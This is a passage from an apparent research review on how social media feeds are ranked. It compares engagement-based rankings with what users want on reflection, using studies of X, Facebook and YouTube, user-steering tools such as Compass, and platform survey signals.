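A less discouraging explanation is that the tweets by opponents may have been unusually hostile, because about half of the tweets in the pool came from the engagement ranking. Someone who rejected them might still welcome a civil argument from the other side. The researchers had too few tweets to test this, but they did try breaking ties between equally rated tweets by preferring those without hostility towards a political group, instead of choosing at random. Hostile content fell sharply, and people did not see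 more from their own side. In the example above, this rule affects only which four of the seven "indifferent" tweets appear, so the feed is just as good by the user's own ratings.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They rated tweets one by one in a survey that took about half an hour, which encourages more thought than scrolling does. This helps when the aim is to learn what people want on reflection, although some participants may have become tired and careless by the last few tweets.

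### What X's ranking has become

All this describes Twitter five months before it was renamed X. In April 2023, the ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, compared with about sixty in the code X published in August 2026. The score is still mostly a weighted sum of these predictions, but the weights have changed, so the audit's numbers can't be assumed to describe X today.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence from feeds collected in September and October 2024. This is the study of 715 users' basic values that Stanford HAI describes. The published paper measures agreement with rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed,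 but at −0.15 with the values that the "For You" ranking amplified. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of it. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with theirs. In the ranking code Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A person who argues with posts she dislikes would then see more of them.

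Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Their data on users' own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement. In the August 2026 weights, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a like, and X has since announced changes meant to reduce the influence of both. If the hypothesis is right, these changes should have reduced the mismatch, but feeds from 2024 can't show whether they did.

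Basic values are also less direct evidence of what users want in their feeds than ratings of individual posts. A user who cares deeply about tradition may not want to read about it on X.

### Feeds without prediction

A chronological feed ranks posts by recency rather than by predicted behaviour or what users want on reflection. People see the latest posts from the accounts they follow, including any they followed on a whim. Based on users' ratings in Milli and colleagues' study, people would have liked the political posts in a chronological feed better than those in a feed ranked by predicted behaviour, but liked the overall selection slightly less.

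The largest experiments with chronological feeds have mostly measured political effects. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes one in which Twitter researchers and outside academics assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed gave more prominence to right-leaning politicians and news sources than to left-leaning ones (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025).

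During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Guess and colleagues measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the switch.

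A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, bears on the worry about narrower feeds. Among 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers reduced some participants' exposure to like-minded sources for three months around the same election, and did not find that such sources polarized people. A feed that shows people more of their own side may therefore harm their attitudes less than one might expect, at least over a few months.

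Gauthier and colleagues suspected that an experiment that switched an algorithm off would miss effects the algorithm had already had on users. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in both directions.

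Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged and shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Those who moved the other way showed no significant change in either. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party (affective polarization) or significantly changed their well-being.

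Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample does not explain this, since about three quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues explain it by arguing that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. However, people who had already opted out of X's default feed may also respond to it differently from everyone else.

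If the explanation is right, a chronological feed still reflects the influence of earlier algorithms. Someone who switches to it after two years of recommendations still sees the accounts that those recommendations led them to follow. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline has the same problem. Because of it, their comparison may understate how much the engagement ranking has changed what people see.

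### Re-ranking with language models

A language model can judge whether a post fits a written description, such as "explains how to grow vegetables" or "insults people who vote differently". Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions they had asked readers about the emotions, partisanship and hostility in the tweets, and its answers led to qualitatively the same results. GPT-4 saw only the text, so it would have missed an insult in an image. It is also easier to judge what a post expresses than whether a particular person wants to see it.

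The description can come from the user. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents such a tool for YouTube Shorts. Its review of earlier systems describes interfaces where people set sliders for topics, values or partisanship and a language model matches posts to the settings. More recent systems let people state their wishes in ordinary language, though people find it hard to do so accurately. Someone who keeps clicking on celebrity gossip can write that she wants less of it, and the system will re-rank posts according to her request instead of her clicks.

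A tool that only re-ranks posts is limited to those the platform has already selected, a problem Milli and colleagues also ran into. If a user asks for local history and the platform's candidates are all gossip and football, no ordering will give her what she asked for. Some tools therefore also insert posts from elsewhere.

Researchers with a social aim can also write the description, as they did in most of the large field experiments. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and a browser extension to move them up or down in people's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues note that moving these posts changed affective polarization, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off had not. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and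 shared.

A feed with less hostility may be good for society and still not be what its user wants. A voter might decide, after some thought, that she wants to read the fiercest critics of the governing party until the election. A system that follows her considered wishes would show her those critics, while one designed to reduce hostility would hide many of them. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, hostility towards the other side stayed roughly constant, so the conflict is not just hypothetical.

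The most ambitious project with a social aim began as a competition. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms, with a panel of experts to choose up to five for testing. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, describes the five that were eventually tested:

- One added relevant news from factual and ideologically diverse sources.
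- One replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.
- One replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes about the two parties.
- One promoted posts with support from both parties.
- One did the same and also removed toxic or outrage-inducing posts.

The organisers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these algorithms or to a control group. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months during the 2024 US election. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the algorithms reduced the project's preregistered index of polarization on average, and that engagement did not fall.

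This is much stronger evidence than a one-off survey, because people used the altered feeds for months on three platforms at once. But all five algorithms are based on an idea of what is good for public debate, so their success does not show that participants received more of what they would want on reflection. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

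Two other recent experiments suggest something similar. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, researchers controlled the ranking of a live feed on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. Their algorithm gave users a more accurate picture of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports another test of alternative rankings. One of the researchers, Jason Burton, concluded from it that feeds need not divide or mislead people. Enjoyment is at least a benefit to users, but people can enjoy a feed that they would rather spend less time on.

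### Whether lower engagement costs the user anything

When a new ranking reduces engagement, the platform usually loses advertising revenue, but users may not be worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they gain from shorter sessions if the content has become less moreish and lose if it has only become duller.

In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, users enjoyed the ideal picks half a point less on a seven-point scale, and enjoyment is part of what many people want from a feed, even on reflection. Participants still felt better off overall, so they apparently thought the lost enjoyment was worth it for one article of about two minutes. They might judge differently if they were tired and every post in their feed were about personal finance.

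The experiments on X and Twitter suggest that people's extra engagement was worth little to them, but they don't show that it harmed them. Twitter's ranking kept people on the platform longer, but they rated its selection only 0.06 standard deviations above a chronological one. On X, the algorithmic feed raised engagement and left well-being unchanged. This is weak evidence either way, because broad questions about life satisfaction may be too coarse to detect the effect of changing a feed. Allcott and colleagues' participants cut their use substantially and showed no detectable change in happiness either.

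Platforms may not lose as much as they fear. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study trusted the company more when it recommended their ideal picks, and Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. But the extra 35 cents a month that people said they would pay is hypothetical, and almost half of the people in a pilot study would have paid nothing. Advertisers would quickly notice a drop from 52 to 40 per cent in the share of people who open an article, which is a loss of almost a quarter of its readers.

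Only longer trials could show whether trust brings people back often enough to make up for this. Such trials are expensive for outsiders. The Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that testing a single ranking algorithm would cost about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants. Participants also have to agree to join a study and, in many cases, to install software that reads their feeds, so they may be more interested in changing their habits than the average user, or less worried about what the software records.

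Even a long trial with typical users would not measure how writers respond when a whole platform changes its ranking. Writers learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. In all of these field experiments, at most a few thousand people saw a feed with a new objective, while writers went on competing for engagement. If a platform ranked everyone's feed by what users say they want, writers would have a reason to produce different posts, and the gains could be larger than the experiments suggest. But writers could also learn to produce posts that people approve of in a survey but don't open.

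## Studies of users who steer the feed themselves

A ranking trained on survey answers requires almost nothing of most users, but only the platform can introduce it. Users can act on their own by changing what they click, pressing "not interested" or installing software that rearranges the feed. Whether this works depends on how much they have to give up before the algorithm responds, and on whether they keep doing it.

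### What it costs to train an algorithm

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali (2025) models users whose System 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and whose System 1 decides for how long. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will bring the most engagement.

One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she hears 10 songs on average each time she accepts the singer, and 4 each time she accepts calm music. If she accepts both every time, the platform does better by suggesting the singer. If she accepts the singer with probability f, a suggestion of the singer brings the platform 10f songs on average, so calm music becomes the better choice for the platform when

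10f < 4, or f < 0.4

She therefore has to turn the singer down more than 60 per cent of the time. Accepting the singer's songs only half the time, instead of always, would achieve nothing, because the singer would still bring the platform 5 songs per suggestion.

Every refusal costs her something, since she does like the singer. Let a session with the singer be worth 8 to her and a session of calm music 10. In the hardest case, other users' tastes make the singer the platform's default, and her best strategy is either to accept the singer every time or to refuse outright. A single refusal is enough in the model, because people who prefer the singer never refuse and the algorithm knows this. Her total rewards are then:

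| Suggestions so far | Always accepts | Refuses the first, then gets calm music |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 80 | 90 |

Refusing pays off only if she looks more than five suggestions ahead. Shirali calls the difficulty of looking that far the burden of alignment, and his general formula gives the same number:

critical horizon = value of the rewarding item / (value of the rewarding item − value of the tempting item) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

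He measures foresight by γ, the weight a user gives to the next suggestion relative to the current one, and defines the horizon as 1/(1 − γ). A horizon of five corresponds to a γ of 0.8. If the singer were worth 9.5, the user would have to look 20 suggestions ahead, and if the singer were worth 5, only two. So steering takes the most foresight when the tempting item is nearly as good as the rewarding one. The user then loses little each time she accepts the tempting item, but the losses add up. In the original example, a user who never refuses is 190 behind after 100 suggestions.

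Now give her a button that signals disinterest, and let pressing it cost her 0.2 in effort. The button identifies her as someone who wants calm music, so she no longer has to prove it by refusing outright. She can accept the singer just under 40 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average, or 3 after the cost of the button. The critical horizon falls to

(10 − 3)/(10 − 8) = 3.5

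If the button takes less effort to press, the user doesn't need to look as far ahead to find it worth pressing. But she still needs some self-control, because the algorithm in the model still maximises engagement. If she pressed the button but listened to the singer every time anyway, the platform would have the information about what she wanted but no reason to provide it.

Other users can make her task easier. Suppose the platform looks only one suggestion ahead, people like her always refuse the singer, and everyone else accepts both kinds of music. When the platform has no data on a user, it can expect 4 songs if it suggests calm music, or 10 if it suggests the singer, but none if the user is like her. If more than 60 per cent of users are like her, the platform suggests calm music by default, and she gets it without having to refuse anything.

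The model probably understates the burden. People sometimes skip songs they like, for example because the phone rings, so one refusal is weak evidence. If the platform needed three refusals instead of one, the break-even point in the example would rise from five suggestions to 15. Shirali's model also assumes that System 2 makes every decision about whether to engage, so temptation affects only how long a session lasts. In Anwar and colleagues' model, temptation also affects the choice itself, and someone who gives in to it can't carry out a strategy of refusing.

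He also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that their aims stay fixed during a session. The same listener who refuses the singer during the day may want to hear that singer in the evening, when the model treats the listener as a different type of user. A real platform that applied those refusals in the evening would recommend the wrong music.

### People who already train their feeds

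Few people calculate a critical horizon, but many adjust their behaviour to influence what they see later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built, and analysed data from 657 people. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so the participants' behaviour could not change what they heard.

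The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. Those told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, and those told about listening time rated 6.4. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They apparently gave up some listening to give the algorithm more information about their taste, the kind of sacrifice Shirali's model describes.

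Participants who are told that likes matter may press the like button to be helpful. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time rated fewer songs than those told nothing about the algorithm, although their instructions did not mention ratings. Still, if people were only trying to improve their own recommendations, the information should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. The comparison between people who did and did not expect recommendations is better evidence, because no participant knew what the other group had been told.

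Surveys suggest that such behaviour is common outside the laboratory too. About 47 per cent of the participants in the music experiment described doing something similar on the platforms they use. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the written answers and its results varied widely between runs. The question also gave examples of what people might do, which could have encouraged them to say yes. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed online workers about TikTok in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, and nearly 60 per cent said they actively curated their feeds.

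One participant in the music experiment hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk recommendations. Others ignored songs they liked so that similar ones would not fill their feed, used private browsing, or kept several accounts. A platform that treats every thumbs-up as a sign of enjoyment will consistently misjudge what these people like. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could even get more likes because users are trying to steer it towards different content.

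Steering can also bring the data closer to users' reflective preferences. A TikTok user in Haupt and colleagues' survey pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy to get away from dark content for a while. The user did not enjoy those videos, but the likes accurately reflected what the user wanted from the feed.

Some users try to influence what other people see. In a survey of 100 people reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had done this by deliberately interacting with content or avoiding it. One wanted to help small creators reach more people, and several tried to limit the spread of content they considered harmful.

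It is less clear whether steering makes people better off. Cen and colleagues leave the question to future research. An earlier theoretical paper, *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), gives an example in which it does. A user likes horror videos and a few comedies. If the user doesn't click on the comedies, the platform identifies them as a horror fan and shows them a more suitable feed, which benefits the platform too. In this example, steering helps any user whose tastes span more than one category, though they have to skip some comedies they would enjoy.

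Haupt and colleagues reach a less favourable result for people with minority tastes, even though the platform in their model has exactly the same goals as its users. The platform first shows a range of content to learn what a new user likes, and then recommends more. A folk music fan among pop fans may skip pop songs she would enjoy, for fear of getting only pop later, and play folk songs she does not like. Haupt and colleagues show that steering can leave users worse off overall, and can also harm others with the same tastes as the person steering.

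They suggest three remedies, all of which require the platform's cooperation. A platform could give more weight to minority tastes when it is unsure about a user, or start with items that reveal more about people but are still likely to please them. It could also promise not to learn from content that almost everyone likes, so that the folk fan could enjoy a hit song without affecting later recommendations.

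### A tool that does the steering

Compass, Barua and colleagues' browser extension for YouTube Shorts, automates much of what these users do by hand. A user types a short preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it as "See More" or "Avoid". A language model then lists the kinds of video that match the preference.

Compass then prompts users for more detail as they scroll. If it cannot determine whether a video matches a preference, it shows the user a question and revises the list based on the answer. If someone dislikes a video game clip, it may suggest avoiding video games altogether. It also occasionally summarises what the person has been watching. Users can swipe past any of these prompts.

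Compass changes the feed in three ways:

- When fewer than 6 per cent of the videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm registers an interest.
- If the algorithm responds too slowly, it inserts matching videos into the feed.
- It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

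In the field study, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version without the prompts. The simpler version let people type the same kinds of preference on a separate page, simulated interest once for each new "See More" preference, and removed unwanted videos. To adjust the feed again, its users had to return to the page and press a button. Participants completed up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days.

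| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements of preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Videos matching an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Rounds of simulated interest | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Ease of use (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The differences in "Avoid" videos and ease of use could be due to chance, but the other four are statistically significant. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds, and their feeds were about as varied as the other group's.

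The gap in refinements is less striking given that 76 of the 92 refinements by Compass users consisted of marking a video as a good or bad example of a preference, mostly in the feed. The other 16, such as editing the list or pausing a preference, averaged two per person, while the seven users of the simpler version made one such change in total. The prompts may therefore have also encouraged people to revisit their preferences in more demanding ways, but the numbers are very small.

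For these percentages, Barua and colleagues used software rather than participants' own judgements to identify the videos each person had wanted. In both groups, the software compared a description of each video with the preferences the person had written. They checked this method against 408 video-preference pairs that participants had labelled. About 79 per cent of the matches it found were correct, but it missed about 41 per cent of the videos that participants considered relevant.

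These errors would affect both groups, though not necessarily equally. Compass uses a similar method to decide when the feed needs more videos on a topic, so the videos it supplied may have matched the user's preferences better by the software's measure than by the user's own judgement. The participants who labelled videos also judged only whether a video fitted a preference, and someone who asks for more cooking videos may not want to see every cooking video.

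A match also doesn't show that people were glad they watched. Compass users rated their time as better spent and their scrolling as more purposeful, but neither difference was statistically significant. These ratings are closer to a reflective preference than a topic match is, so they deserve more attention than the 49.3 per cent. Nearly all the preferences were about topics such as football, recipes or AI-generated videos, and few people wrote about compulsive use. Because the sessions had a planned length, the study doesn't show whether Compass would help someone who wants to scroll less, as a self-imposed time limit might.

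With 15 people, a few unusual participants could greatly change the results. All were recruited through personal connections, and 14 were between 18 and 24. The researchers assigned people to the two versions alternately, not at random, and the groups differed from the start. Five of the seven people with the simpler version normally spent at least two hours a day on social media, while none of the eight Compass users spent more than two. Heavy users may be less inclined to adjust settings, or their feeds may be harder to change.

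The gap in the share of matching videos also narrowed over time. The share rose by about 6 percentage points per session with the simpler version and stayed flat with Compass, though Compass feeds still matched better at the end. In a longer study, Compass's advantage might be smaller, and people might tire of the prompts, which they already swiped past 72 per cent of the time.

The results suggest that software can move a YouTube feed towards topics a user names, and that people will say more about their preferences when asked while scrolling. But the study can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the automatic steering. Compass simulated interest almost four times as often as the simpler version did, and it inserted 107 videos directly. A version that steered just as often without asking users any questions might have produced much of the same improvement.

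### Buttons, topics and written requests

Platforms have long offered simpler controls, such as "show more", "show less" and "not interested" buttons. The Mozilla Foundation examined YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), whose subtitle describes them as ineffective. Barua and colleagues cite the study as evidence that negative feedback on YouTube has limited impact. The study is four years old, so it is not a reliable guide to what the buttons do now.

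YouTube may respond better to signs of interest than to complaints. The simpler version of Compass only simulated watching and liking, and inserted nothing into feeds, yet the feeds still moved towards the requested topics. However, participants' own viewing could have contributed to the shift, and the study did not test YouTube's "not interested" button separately.

Research systems such as CTRL-Rec (Carroll and colleagues, 2025) accept written requests, which take more effort than a click. Only a small fraction of people ever build their own feeds on platforms that allow it, according to a 2025 study of Bluesky by Quelle and Bovet that Barua and colleagues cite.

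The simpler version of Compass gives an idea of how people might use a topic control. Its seven users were willing to say what they wanted, and wrote 74 preferences, more than ten each. But they hardly ever changed a preference afterwards, and on average they pressed the button to readjust the feed less than twice each. One forgot the tool existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". The users had received a one-hour introduction and $80 for taking part. Ordinary users, who get neither, would probably use such a control even less.

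### Why people leave the controls alone

Present bias fills a user's feed with clips, and it also discourages her from correcting the feed, because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later. Suppose finding and pressing a button takes 1 unit of effort immediately and improves her later viewing by 1.5 units in total. If she gives future rewards a weight of 0.6, as in the earlier example of the clip and the documentary, the improvement is worth only 0.9 to her while she is scrolling, so she does not press the button. A day ahead, she would have wanted to press it, because the effort would also have been in the future and would have counted for only 0.6.

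People are also less likely to use a control if they can't see whether it works. A button may change the feed only gradually, so the next few videos may look the same whether or not it works. One user of the simpler version of Compass did not know whether her preferences were too vague or too specific. Compass users pressed "like" and "dislike" much more often than the other group, and Barua and colleagues attribute this to the immediate response, since a press could lead Compass to suggest a new preference. But a visible response does not prove that a control works. Barua and colleagues cite a study of placebo effects in feed settings (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018), and Compass's notifications could likewise have made people feel more in control than they were.

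Many people also have no clear request until something in the feed annoys them. Participants in the Compass study mostly wrote preferences in response to a video they had just seen or something in their daily lives. To use a settings page, people have to remember it while watching videos and think of their preferences after leaving the feed.

### Effort against accuracy

A single click takes little effort but gives the platform little information. Someone who presses "not interested" on a video of a street fight may object to violence, to that channel, or to seeing the same clip for the third time. She can make herself clearer by pressing the button on many similar videos, but that takes more effort, and she still has to guess what the algorithm has inferred.

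A written request can be more precise, but people often write something broad, such as "lifestyle" or "memes". Barua and colleagues found that matching got worse when a language model expanded short preference names into lists, mainly for broad topics. The model expanded "lifestyle" into healthy eating, sleep, stress management and more, when the user had only part of that in mind. Compass still used the lists because they gave people something concrete to correct.

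The software identified relevant videos somewhat better when users made the extra effort to label two examples. With only the name of a preference, 78 per cent of the software's matches were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the relevant videos. When the researchers added two videos that the participant had labelled as relevant, 94 per cent of the matches were correct, but the software found only 69 per cent of the relevant videos. Adding a single example did not improve the overall balance between accuracy and coverage. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each method's cut-off using the same data on which they tested it.

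Compass reduces the effort by prompting users mainly about borderline cases. Users gave usable answers to 34 per cent of prompts about uncertain matches and 9 per cent of those about confident ones. But Compass never prompted them about an uncertain "Avoid" match, partly because its threshold was too strict for the broad preferences they had written. Someone who typed "memes", for example, got no help specifying which ones.

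Removing the effort entirely would also have a drawback. Barua and colleagues cite research on self-tracking in which automatic recording was accurate but removed the benefit people got from noticing their own behaviour. Software that never asks people questions may also remove an occasion to reflect. A legal right to switch off personalised ranking requires only one decision, but using it doesn't show the platform what the person would rather see.

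Steering the feed is also hardest for the users who most need a better one. In Shirali's model, patient users steer the algorithm while impatient users adapt to it. A platform that relied on voluntary controls would therefore learn most about the reflective preferences of users with enough foresight to use those controls. It would have to infer other users' reflective preferences from their clicks or ask them directly.

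## What platforms, courts and regulators have recorded

Instead of waiting for users to press buttons, platforms can ask a small number of people what they think of a post, use a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Facebook and YouTube have both done this for years, though most of what outsiders know about the results comes from company statements, leaked documents and lawsuits.

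### From a few answers to everyone's feed

*Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) reports that by 2016 Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate posts from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. The "worth your time" surveys followed in 2019. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains that Facebook uses the answers to identify signs that someone will find a link worthwhile, then combines these signs with information about the post, including who it is from and how much engagement it has received. Facebook later extended the method to photos and videos.

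According to Engadget's *Facebook tweaks News Feed to focus on close friends and relevant links*, Facebook surveyed hundreds of thousands of people for the 2019 changes and found no general trend in what makes a post worth someone's time, so it could not simply promote one type of post for everybody. In 2021 it began testing further questions, such as whether a post was inspirational. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, argues that surveys give a more complete picture because people mostly answer them when they are not immediately reacting to a post, but adds that engagement will remain one of many signals.

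YouTube describes a similar system in a post about its recommendations. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Someone who watches three ten-minute videos and rates them five, four and two has 30 minutes of watch time but only 20 of valued watchtime. A model trained on these ratings predicts the ratings of everyone who was not asked or did not reply.

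In the earlier example, a survey term could lift the cooking lesson, which scored 0.70, above the street fights, which scored 1.30. Suppose the model predicts a 20 per cent chance that the user would call the fights worth her time and a 60 per cent chance for the lesson. With a weight of 1 on the survey term, the fights still score higher, at 1.50 to the lesson's 1.30. The lesson comes first only if the weight is above 1.5. Neither Facebook's nor YouTube's account gives the weight, so outsiders can't tell how often the surveys change what people see. Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land that the weight of each signal varies between people and over time for the same person.

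### Where the surveys fall short

The predictions can be weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, one of which reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, such a model puts two randomly chosen posts in the right order about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model helps more when there are many posts to choose from. If a platform picks the 10 posts with the highest predictions out of 500, people will rate them about half a standard deviation above average.

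Non-response is harder to fix because it can create a systematic bias. Suppose half of a video's viewers are glad they watched it and half regret it, and 3 per cent of the glad viewers answer the survey but only 1 per cent of the others do. Three quarters of the answers will then be favourable, however many people the platform asks. YouTube tests its model on answers kept out of the training data, but those answers also come from people who respond to surveys, so the test can't detect this bias.

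People may also give answers that make them look good. Several workshop participants had found large differences between answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and answers to whether it would make people angry. Pollsters have long used indirect questions like the second, because respondents find it easier to admit things about others. Five-point scales are also a problem, because hardly anyone picks less than a four. Cunningham and colleagues call "worth your time" a low bar that does not separate the fairly good from the very good. YouTube has tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with four favourable options out of five.

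Platforms can also choose the wording that gives them the answers they want. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Such answers can help a company defend showing certain posts less often, but they are not independent evidence of what users want, because the company chose the question to match a judgement it had already made.

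The predictor also relies partly on the behaviour it is supposed to correct. Two people might both watch every prank video to the end, though one is glad afterwards and the other regrets it. If neither has answered a survey and their records are otherwise the same, the model makes the same prediction for both. That prediction can still improve on watch time. If most surveyed people with such records regret the pranks, the model will predict regret for both users, and the feed will show them fewer. A survey of a few users can therefore correct a bias that most people with similar records share, but not one that varies among them.

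Ratings of single items also don't measure how long people want to stay. A viewer who meant to watch two videos and watched twelve might give each of them four stars, and YouTube would count all of that viewing time as valued. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem on surveys implies that questions about whole sessions could reveal the overrun. In 2023 YouTube asked people about their experience of its home page that day, but the problems it listed were about content, such as too many clickbait videos, and none was about having watched for too long.

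### Reading other signals through one trusted signal

A platform with few survey answers could instead pick one kind of behaviour it trusts and use that to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call this an anchor. They tried the idea on Twitter's notifications, which tell a user, for instance, that three friends have liked a tweet. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

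A simplified version shows how the inference works. The platform first assumes that users value half of all notifications. If users press the button on 1 per cent of notifications overall, and never on those they value, they must press it on 2 per cent of those they do not value. For any other behaviour, such as replying,

chance that the user did not value it = (rate of presses among notifications with a reply) / (2 per cent)

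Suppose users press the button on 0.2 per cent of the notifications they reply to and 0.8 per cent of those they click. The chance that they did not value the notification is then 10 per cent after a reply and 40 per cent after a click. A reply is much better evidence of value than a click, and the platform can infer this from the button presses without anyone setting the weights by hand.

The simplified version works only if replying or clicking does not affect whether someone presses the button. Twitter users often clicked a notification before pressing the button, probably to find out what the notification was about. If this raised the press rate among clicked notifications from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent, the estimated chance that users valued them would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. A click would then look like evidence that users did not value the notification. A press rate above 2 per cent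 would produce a negative probability.

Both things happened in the Twitter data, which covered three days and millions of users. A model that linked behaviours only through value produced mostly negative probabilities. A better model allowed for technical requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it, but put the chance of value after a click at 0.32, well below the starting point of 0.5. When Milli, Belli and Hardt also let clicking and opening affect the use of the button, the estimate rose to 0.65 for a click and was 0.93 for a reply.

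Milli, Belli and Hardt prove that value is identifiable in this full model if three conditions hold. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user has done, no other behaviour may depend on the anchor, and a press must be equally strong evidence whatever the user did before it. The platform must also know how often people click and open the notifications they value. They estimated these rates by comparing notifications sent at random, none of which they assumed users valued, with notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm, half of which they assumed users valued. For example, if users clicked 5 per cent of the random notifications and 10 per cent of the chosen ones, these assumptions imply that users clicked 15 per cent of those they valued.

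Impulse can distort the estimates at this step. An algorithm trained to get clicks will select tempting notifications as well as useful ones, and the comparison counts all the additional clicks as signs of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge this and describe the step as a rough heuristic that needs care.

The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Someone who enjoys gossip tonight but regrets the lost hour tomorrow has no reason to press "See less often" while reading it, so the model will tend to treat the gossip as valued. A button that people used the next morning would come closer to measuring their reflective preferences. Favourites would have been a poor anchor because people also used them to bookmark tweets or end conversations politely.

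Milli, Belli and Hardt checked whether the estimates looked sensible, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They also suggest testing the model against survey answers, but did not do so in this work. The method is a principled way to set weights, though there is no evidence yet that a feed using those weights gives people more of what they want on reflection.

### What platforms say about retention

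Cunningham and colleagues' report came out of a workshop with 18 participants, and several co-authors worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest. Those co-authors had seen internal experiments that outsiders rarely see, but they also had an interest in the industry's reputation. The report usefully separates what participants said from what public evidence supports.

Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. Several had found that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with whether people kept coming back over the long term. Other surveys showed no such link, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether it exists. A correlation would not prove much, because contented users may both give better ratings and return more often.

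The public evidence is better for quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait or spam. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. When YouTube began to demote tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

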